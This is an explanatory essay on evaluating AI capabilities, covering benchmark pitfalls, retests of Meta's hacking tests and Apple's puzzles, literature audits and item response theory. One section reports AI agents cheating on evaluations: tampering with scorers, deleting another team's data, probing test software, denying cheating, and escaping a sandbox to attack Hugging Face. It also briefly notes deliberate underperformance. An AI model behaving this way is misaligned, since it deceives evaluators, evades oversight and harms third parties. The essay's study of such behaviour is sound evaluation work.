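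The evaluator reruns the 30 with a larger budget, and the system solves 12. The score is now 57%, with 43 failures left. Suppose 8 of the 43 failed tasks contain diagrams, and the system solves all 8 when it gets a written description instead. Those failures show a weakness in reading diagrams. The evaluator should report both the 57% score on the tasks as written and the 65% score with the diagrams described. The remaining 35 failures are still candidates for a missing ability, down from 80 under the original score.

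Rerunning only the failures favors the system, because it gets a second chance at those tasks while lucky successes go unchecked. A system with an even chance of solving each task would score 50% on the first run and 75% after a rerun of its failures, with no change in ability or conditions. The evaluator should therefore rerun some of the successes too. With a large set of results, the evaluator can also use statistical models to find surprising failures that deserve a closer look.

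Some causes of failure won't show up in any of these checks. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers who looked inside one found that it had developed a general method but kept making mistakes on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with it. This matters little to someone using such a system today, since the answers are wrong either way, but it matters more to an evaluator who has to say what the system could do after a bit more training. A model may also underperform deliberately, and its behaviour alone may not reveal this.

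### High scores that mislead

High scores need the same scrutiny as failures. The simplest problem is that the system may have seen the test questions in training. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of causal reasoning which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs. The usual remedy is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a system scores 92% on the published questions and 70% on the new ones, 70% is the better estimate of its ability. Rewording the old questions takes less work, but it is hard to know how much rewording is enough.

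A system can also do well on new questions by using a shortcut that works on them. BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. That rule fails on "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped. Tasks that closely resemble the training tasks can also hide a weakness, as Bhatia's random puzzle boards did.

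An unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that adds by a procedure no human uses is still competent at addition if the procedure works on new sums, but a model that only looks up memorised sums is not. Memorisation may still be enough for a narrow job. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a man who has memorised which vases are forgeries can work well for an auctioneer who handles only those vases.

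Cheating is harder to deal with because it can produce a high score even on a new, well-designed test. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring program or taking a forbidden route to the goal. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives each model's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The table adds some rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

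| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

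These rates can help an evaluator decide how many successful runs to read. A success by Gemini 3.8 Flash deserves much more suspicion than one by GPT-6.2 Astra. But the evaluator can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting the rates, because they come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, and some of the cheating there wouldn't inflate a capability score much. For example, one agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

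Models also try to cheat on tests of capability. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, while others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the testing software for answers. Many of these attempts may have failed.

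Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Reading their written reasoning didn't catch every case either. The UK institute has people check the records of runs before it publishes capability results, which is slow but seems necessary for now. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

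How often AI agents cheat on a test depends partly on its setup. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team, so an evaluator who uses a scaffold with several agents should check those runs separately for cheating.

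Cheating can be evidence of a different ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. A score obtained this way would not show whether the agents could do the set tasks, but the break-in was strong evidence that they could hack.

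Cheating also doesn't show that a system couldn't have done the task honestly. Suppose the evaluator of the 100 tasks reads the 57 successful runs and finds that the system cheated in 6. Its honest score could be anywhere from 51% to 57%. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to close the loopholes and rerun those 6 tasks.

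## Cases in which a capability was underestimated

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that researchers who wanted to counter hype about language AI often played down its successes, and so spread misleading claims about what the best systems couldn't do. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. Later papers cited the result as if it described current systems, even after much stronger systems had replaced the ones Jia and Liang tested.

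Bowman thought that understating what AI systems can do makes researchers less credible when they warn about present harms, such as biased hiring software, and leaves people less prepared for more powerful systems. The risk of understatement is greater when a system's skills are uneven, because even a very capable system will fail strikingly at some tasks.

### Meta's hacking tests

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) tested whether language models could exploit security flaws in small programs. A generator wrote most of the programs at random so that models couldn't have memorised them, and each generated program came with a working solution that the model didn't see. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, which involve a common kind of memory error, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models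 were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence, but that the ability might grow as models got better at coding.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated two groups of these tests. They thought the original conditions were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with the answer alone, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything. Their own setup, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, do calculations in Python, watch the program run and check whether an attempt had worked. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the retest:

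| Test and setup | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same with a shortcut removed: Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| The same with a shortcut removed: Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

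The rise from 5% to 100% came from both a better setup and repeated attempts. The setup accounted for most of the gain, since a single attempt with Naptime already scored 71%. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions, which earn half marks, so repeated attempts alone would not have revealed the ability.

The memory corruption results are less dramatic. Better crash detection by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's one-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, and Naptime's tools then added very little to that score. When Glazunov and Brand read the results, they also found that some of these programs had an unintended and much easier solution, which had inflated Naptime's best score for GPT-4 Turbo. After they removed it, that score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

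The tools didn't give the answers away, since they barely helped a weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's best-of-20 score on the buffer overflow tests was 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Adding one sentence to the instructions, explaining that the task was to find and exploit a flaw, raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with Naptime from 0.26 to 0.72.

Most of the error came from weak testing, but uneven skills made it worse. The task required some exact calculation, which language models of the time were bad at. Under Meta's rules, that weakness was enough to hide a model's ability to understand the flaw.

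The retest did not show that the models were dangerous. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw, and the model always had the information needed to send the program input, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, rightly argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities but that Meta's tests couldn't have established this.

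### Apple's puzzles

A year later, researchers at Apple reported a failure that drew much more attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each attempted four kinds of puzzle whose size the researchers could increase step by step:

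- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** The player swaps n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Some actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
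- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The collapse began at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) in Checker Jumping, and at only three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), critics of AI went further and treated the results as conclusive evidence that such models don't truly reason.

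The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Its most damaging objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had tested such cases and counted every one as a failure. The researchers removed these cases from a later version of the study, saying that the puzzle changes character when it needs a bigger boat. They also pointed out that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

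Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed everything above 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models were instead ending their answers early, quoting one that had done so to save space. That explanation doesn't fit the detailed results either. A model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas these models typically made a wrong move around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require.

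When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy. Lawsen acknowledged that the experiment had too few trials for firm conclusions. Textbook solutions to the puzzle are also so common that a model could reproduce one without planning anything. Shojaee and colleagues gave a similar reason for not allowing tools. They compared a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands.

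### Slips or a failure to reason

Small random errors would produce much the same sudden collapse, though both sides thought it needed a special explanation. If a system makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of making n moves without an error is pⁿ, and each extra disk roughly doubles n.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
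| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

If a system makes each move with 99% accuracy, adding three disks to the puzzle lowers its success rate from 73% to 8%, even though it is no worse at each move.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built their reply to Apple on this distinction. They separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. The number of steps H that a system can complete with a success rate s is roughly:

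H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the system do jobs ten times as long.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested execution without planning by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, then naming words one after another and asking for the running total. Most of the models tested first were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps when it had to answer without reasoning. Models also made more mistakes when the record of earlier steps contained their own errors. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem and lasted much longer. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

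The experiment doesn't prove that slips caused Apple's result, because adding numbers isn't the same as moving disks. But one of Apple's own findings supports that explanation. Telling a model how to solve Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which is what we would expect if it already knew the method and went wrong while carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the same finding as a sign of a more fundamental limitation in following logical steps.

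The failure on River Crossing is harder to attribute to errors accumulating over many moves. A system with 99% accuracy per move would get through 11 moves about 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the 11-move crossing even though it was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger crossing puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in training data. If they are right, this failure has the same cause as the failure of Bhatia's puzzle model on easy boards.

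Apple therefore erred both by including unsolvable and oversized puzzles in its tests and by drawing a broad conclusion from uneven skills. The models did struggle with long lists of moves, but this was poor evidence about their reasoning in general.

### Failures that survived a better test

A better test does not always show that a model has the capability it seemed to lack. Some of the failures reported in these disputes were real, and users needed to hear about them.

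Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of Apple's puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, which removed the problem of long answers. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and began having trouble at four disks. The pair usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

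In a retest of Apple's River Crossing puzzle that used only solvable versions, the model reliably took 100 pairs across, but with a boat that holds four, which makes the puzzle easy at any size. One pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, so that nobody is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Success shows that the model could keep track of a long routine, but not that it could search for a difficult solution. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Apple was therefore right that the model family of the time found such crossings difficult, although it was wrong to include impossible ones.

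So Apple's finding is defensible as a claim that mid-2025 reasoning models couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred dependent moves on their own. That limit mattered to anyone planning to let one run a long procedure unchecked.

Newer models have changed the results, though the evidence on these puzzles is patchy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzles. They again report sharp drops, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain size. They take an abrupt drop as a sign that a model is matching patterns, because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But their own paper gives the pⁿ formula and notes that small errors compound into a sharp collapse, so this inference is weak.

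A purpose-built system has solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle far larger than those in dispute. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, which splits the puzzle into single moves and has copies of a language model vote on each one. MAKER solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this. The result belongs to the whole system and is weak evidence of how well one model plans, but it shows that engineers can work around unreliable execution.

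The current leading models are more capable than any model in these studies. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier to planning.

### An unexplained gap on RE-Bench

According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic scored its model Sonnet 3.6 (the common nickname for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) at 0.21 on a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had already obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same subset. Nobody has fully explained the discrepancy in public.

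Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own test, 0.03 higher than the older model. The two organisations' results for the older model differed by ten times that amount. An evaluator who saw only Anthropic's figures would have placed Sonnet 3.7 well below a level that its predecessor had already reached.

Anthropic stated that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic did a worse job of drawing out the model's ability, but allows that there may be a good reason and asks the company to explain. Differences in time limits, hardware or the number of attempts could all contribute to the gap between the scores, though there is no sign that uneven skills did. The request is fair, because without the details we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real underestimate.

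A similar case at Google DeepMind is easier to interpret. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman argues that the higher figure is closer to the model's practical usefulness, because people can often try again or pick the best of several results. That seems right here, since research code usually has a measurable score that people can use to pick the best result.

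### Papers about models that others had overtaken

The cases so far involve a few prominent tests. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits the academic literature for the same problem. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of the paper, which was first published in May.

They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 met their criteria, chiefly that the paper had tested a named model on a practical task. Many of the tasks were in medicine, law, coding, education or science. A language model sorted the records, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best model publicly available when the tests took place. The index combines many benchmarks into one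 scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

This comparison was possible for 12,668 papers. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leader. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the papers' best models and the leader grew by about 4 points a year, because new models appeared faster than researchers adopted them.

The direction of this result is solid, but its size is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a date for the tests. For the rest, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52. Some of the more startling figures also depend on assumptions. The audit lists 995 papers from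 2025 and 2026 whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5.

The evidence for poor reporting is stronger. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, which is the habit Bowman described, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year.

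About 8.9% of the papers for which a human comparison would be expected had all of these problems: a model at least 12 points behind, missing or minimal settings, and a general conclusion about AI with no human comparison. Under a looser definition, the share is 36.8%.

Gringras and Salahshoor are clear that the audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached the wrong answer, since a new model may also fail a task that an old one failed. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models, but found no sign of this. The estimated difference was −0.29 points (confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). The evidence therefore doesn't support the suspicion that sceptics choose weak models in order to see them fail.

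The differences between fields may matter most when judging an uneven system. The median gap was 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning. Even if current models were equally good at both, an evaluator who built a capability profile from published papers would tend to find AI weaker at education because of the models researchers chose to test.

### Warning signs

The easiest sign to spot that a test may be underestimating capability is that nearly every model scores close to zero. Most models got nothing on Meta's buffer overflow tests, and all the reasoning models Apple tested failed its largest puzzles. The models may really lack the ability, but the evaluator should check whether a capable person could pass under the same rules. A security researcher who couldn't run the program or take notes would struggle with Meta's tests, and Apple's river-crossing puzzle has no solution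 with six pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple would have caught this mistake if it had generated a working solution for each puzzle, as Meta did for its challenges.

Evaluators should also be suspicious of a low score when a change of setup moves the score more than a new model does. Adding one sentence raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72, and on RE-Bench, using a different organisation's setup had ten times the effect of using a newer version of the model. In such cases, a low score from a single setup is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and it is weaker still if the report omits the settings, because nobody can find out what caused the difference.

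These signs justify a retest, but the retest may confirm the failure, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi.

The most common sign of an underestimate in these cases is a conclusion much broader than the test. Meta generalised from small practice programs to the future of cyber attack and defence, Apple from four puzzles to general reasoning, and about half of the audited abstracts from particular models to AI as a whole. A simple precaution is to name the model, date, tools and task in the conclusion. Apple's would then have read: "In tests published in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, working without tools, usually made a mistake in Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than about eight disks."

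## Measuring ability with item response theory

Conclusions that name the model, the tools and the task are accurate but hard to compare. If one system scores 70% on an easy test and another scores 40% on a hard test, the percentages don't show which is more capable. Educational testers have the same problem when students sit different versions of an exam, and they solve it with item response theory (IRT), which estimates test-takers' abilities and question difficulties together, on one scale.

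### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question, or item, a difficulty, b. The chance of a right answer, P, depends only on the gap between them:

One-parameter model: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by about 2.7. Zero has no special meaning, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. As Gregory Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, chess ratings use essentially the same equation. A player's rating corresponds to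 ability, and the opponent's rating corresponds to difficulty.

The one-parameter model assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. Real items differ, so the next version adds a discrimination, a:

Two-parameter model: P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Raising an item's discrimination from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 88% for a system one unit above the item's difficulty, and reduces it from 27% to 12% for a system one unit below.

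Both versions predict that a very weak system will almost never succeed, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. The last version adds a guessing floor, c:

Three-parameter model: P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With four options, c is about 0.25, so a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of a right answer.

To estimate an ability, the evaluator finds the value of θ that makes the system's actual answers most likely. In the one-parameter model, this is the value at which the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number, so the estimate depends on how many of the items the system solved, regardless of which ones.

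### Two systems with the same ability

Suppose a test has five items, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. System F solves the three easiest and system G solves the three hardest. The one-parameter model gives both systems an ability of 0.59, because at that ability the predicted chances of success add up to 3, the number of items each system solved.

The evaluator can tell them apart by measuring how surprising each answer is. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the squared standardised residual is:

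z² = (x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

| Difficulty | Predicted chance | F's answer | F's z² | G's answer | G's z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 93% | Right | 0.07 | Wrong | 13.3 |
| −1 | 83% | Right | 0.20 | Wrong | 4.9 |
| 0 | 64% | Right | 0.55 | Right | 0.55 |
| 1 | 40% | Wrong | 0.66 | Right | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20% | Wrong | 0.24 | Right | 4.1 |
| Mean | | | 0.35 | | 4.9 |

Psychometricians call the mean of these values the outfit statistic. It should be around 1 for a test-taker who fits the model. F's 0.35 is low because its answers follow item difficulty more closely than the model predicts, with no slips on easy items and no lucky hits on hard ones. G's 4.9 is very high, and more than half of it comes from the failure on the easiest item. A system with a true ability of 0.59 that fitted the model would give answers at least as surprising as G's about once in 700 tests.

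A related statistic, infit, divides the sum of (x − P)² by the sum of P(1 − P), which reduces the influence of a single unexpected answer. Infit is 0.43 for F and 3.2 for G, so G still looks odd.

The ability estimate has therefore hidden G's jaggedness, and the fit statistic has exposed it. More elaborate models don't remove the problem. They can even give G very different abilities for the same five answers:

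| Statistical model | F's ability | G's ability |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Two-parameter, with a discrimination of 2 on the three hardest items and 1 on the others | 0.58 | 1.61 |
| Three-parameter, with a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.25 | 0.30 | As low as possible |

The two-parameter model gives more weight to items that discriminate sharply, which in this example are the ones G solved. With the guessing floor added, the most likely explanation of G's answers is that it has no ability and guessed three items correctly. The evaluator could find out whether G guessed by giving it the same items several more times, but would not know to do so from the ability estimate alone.

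Fit statistics show only whether a system is unusual compared with the test-takers whose answers were used to estimate the difficulties. G's failure on the item with difficulty −2 is strange if that estimate came from people. If the difficulties were instead estimated from AI systems, and nearly all of them failed the item, the item would be rated as hard and G's failure would be no surprise. Of the two best-known scales of AI ability, one takes its difficulties from AI systems and the other from people.

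### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that applies a two-parameter model to benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each AI model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which plays the role of discrimination:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

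The slope shows how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

The index can compare two AI models that took different tests, provided that other models took both tests. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the easier one, and model Y scores 50% on the harder one. Model Z took both and scored 73% and 27%, which puts its capability 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's. The two difficulties are therefore 20 points apart, so Y is 20 points more capable than X.

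This works only if Z is about equally good at both kinds of task. Suppose the harder benchmark tests coding and Z is unusually good at it, so that Z scores 50% there instead of 27%. The two benchmarks now seem to be only 10 points apart, and Y's estimated capability drops by 10 points although nothing about Y has changed. With many linking models, such quirks tend to cancel out unless most of the models share the same one.

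Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and reports a 90% interval for each model. The raw scale is arbitrary, so Epoch rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. The table gives some values that Epoch published when the index was new in 2025, with the same models' scores on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and on FrontierMath.

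| Model | Index | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (long reasoning) | 139.2 | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano (medium reasoning) | 139.2 | 74% | 7% |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

Later models have scored above the upper anchor. According to Lewis, by August 2026 the index placed GPT-5 midway between o3 and GPT-5.2. If o3's score hasn't changed much, GPT-5.2 would be at about 156.

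Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano are a real example of a pair like F and G. Their index values differ by only 0.01, yet GPT-5 nano scored 16 points higher on the mock AIME. Claude presumably scored higher on benchmarks outside mathematics. Someone choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either, even for purely mathematical work.

Ho and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing each actual score with the one their formula predicted, as with the residuals in the five-item test. On average, the predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 results. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this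 as weak evidence that the two companies aim for different strengths. A second dimension of this kind also appeared in a principal component analysis of nearly the same data.

Epoch now publishes separate index values for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, on the same scale as the general index. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with 160 overall. These values are relative to other AI models, though, so if every model is bad at noticing that a website is boring, none of them will have a low value for it.

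### What the index leaves out

IRT was designed for individual questions, but the index treats a whole benchmark as one item. This lets Epoch include far more benchmarks, because developers often publish only the overall score. However, it hides any unevenness within a benchmark. The imaginary systems C, which solved the easiest 60% of the tasks, and E, which solved the hardest 60% of the same tasks, would both enter the index as 60%.

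Using whole benchmarks also makes the result depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same.

The data are also sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible combinations. An ability test for people may have hundreds of items and thousands of test takers. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in measuring how capable a model is. That minimum is sensible, but four benchmarks can't cover the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework, let alone the skills that developers rarely test.

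The index may not count some weaknesses at all. Lewis understands that it leaves out vision benchmarks for models that can't see. This is a fair way to estimate a text-only model's general ability, much as an examiner wouldn't give a blind candidate zero on a visual puzzle. But the index then doesn't reflect a weakness that would rule the model out for many jobs. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

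A model's value can also change slightly even if it hasn't been retested, because all the values are estimated together and every new result enters the calculation. The difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially unsettled. Few models have done well on these benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate how hard the benchmarks are. An evaluator who quotes an index value should therefore give its date.

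### Looking for an acceleration

A long series of capability estimates may show whether AI progress is speeding up. No single benchmark can do this for long because models soon reach its maximum score. Ho and colleagues tested this use of the estimates on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. When they doubled the speed of progress for all models, their method usually detected the change within two to three months if the data had moderate noise. But when the data contained no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

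At that false alarm rate, most alarms could be false. Suppose one period in five contains a real acceleration and the method catches every one. Among 100 periods, it would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

In the real data, they found that progress sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold. METR's time horizon, which uses different tasks, also seemed to speed up that year. This agreement is weaker evidence if the two measures aren't independent, and Lewis gives a reason to doubt that they are. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released the first reasoning models. So the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths. The newer benchmarks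 also discriminated about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and METR's suite has a similar divide between its short, simple tasks and its longer ones. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration on both scales when models moved from the older kind of test to the newer.

Lewis calls this far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become more discriminating while progress also sped up, in which case the formula would have handled the change correctly. WeirdML alone showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation, although a single benchmark is weak evidence.

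The question has since become more pressing. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on METR's study of the AECI, Anthropic's own index. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence. The answer depends partly on whether the benchmarks behind the AECI changed in the same months.

### Human time as difficulty

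METR takes its difficulties from people. It times skilled professionals on each task and uses the time they need as the task's difficulty. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In IRT terms, the logarithm of the horizon, h, is the model's ability, and the logarithm of the human time, t, is the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

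The logarithms are to base 2, so β determines how much each doubling of task length reduces the chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

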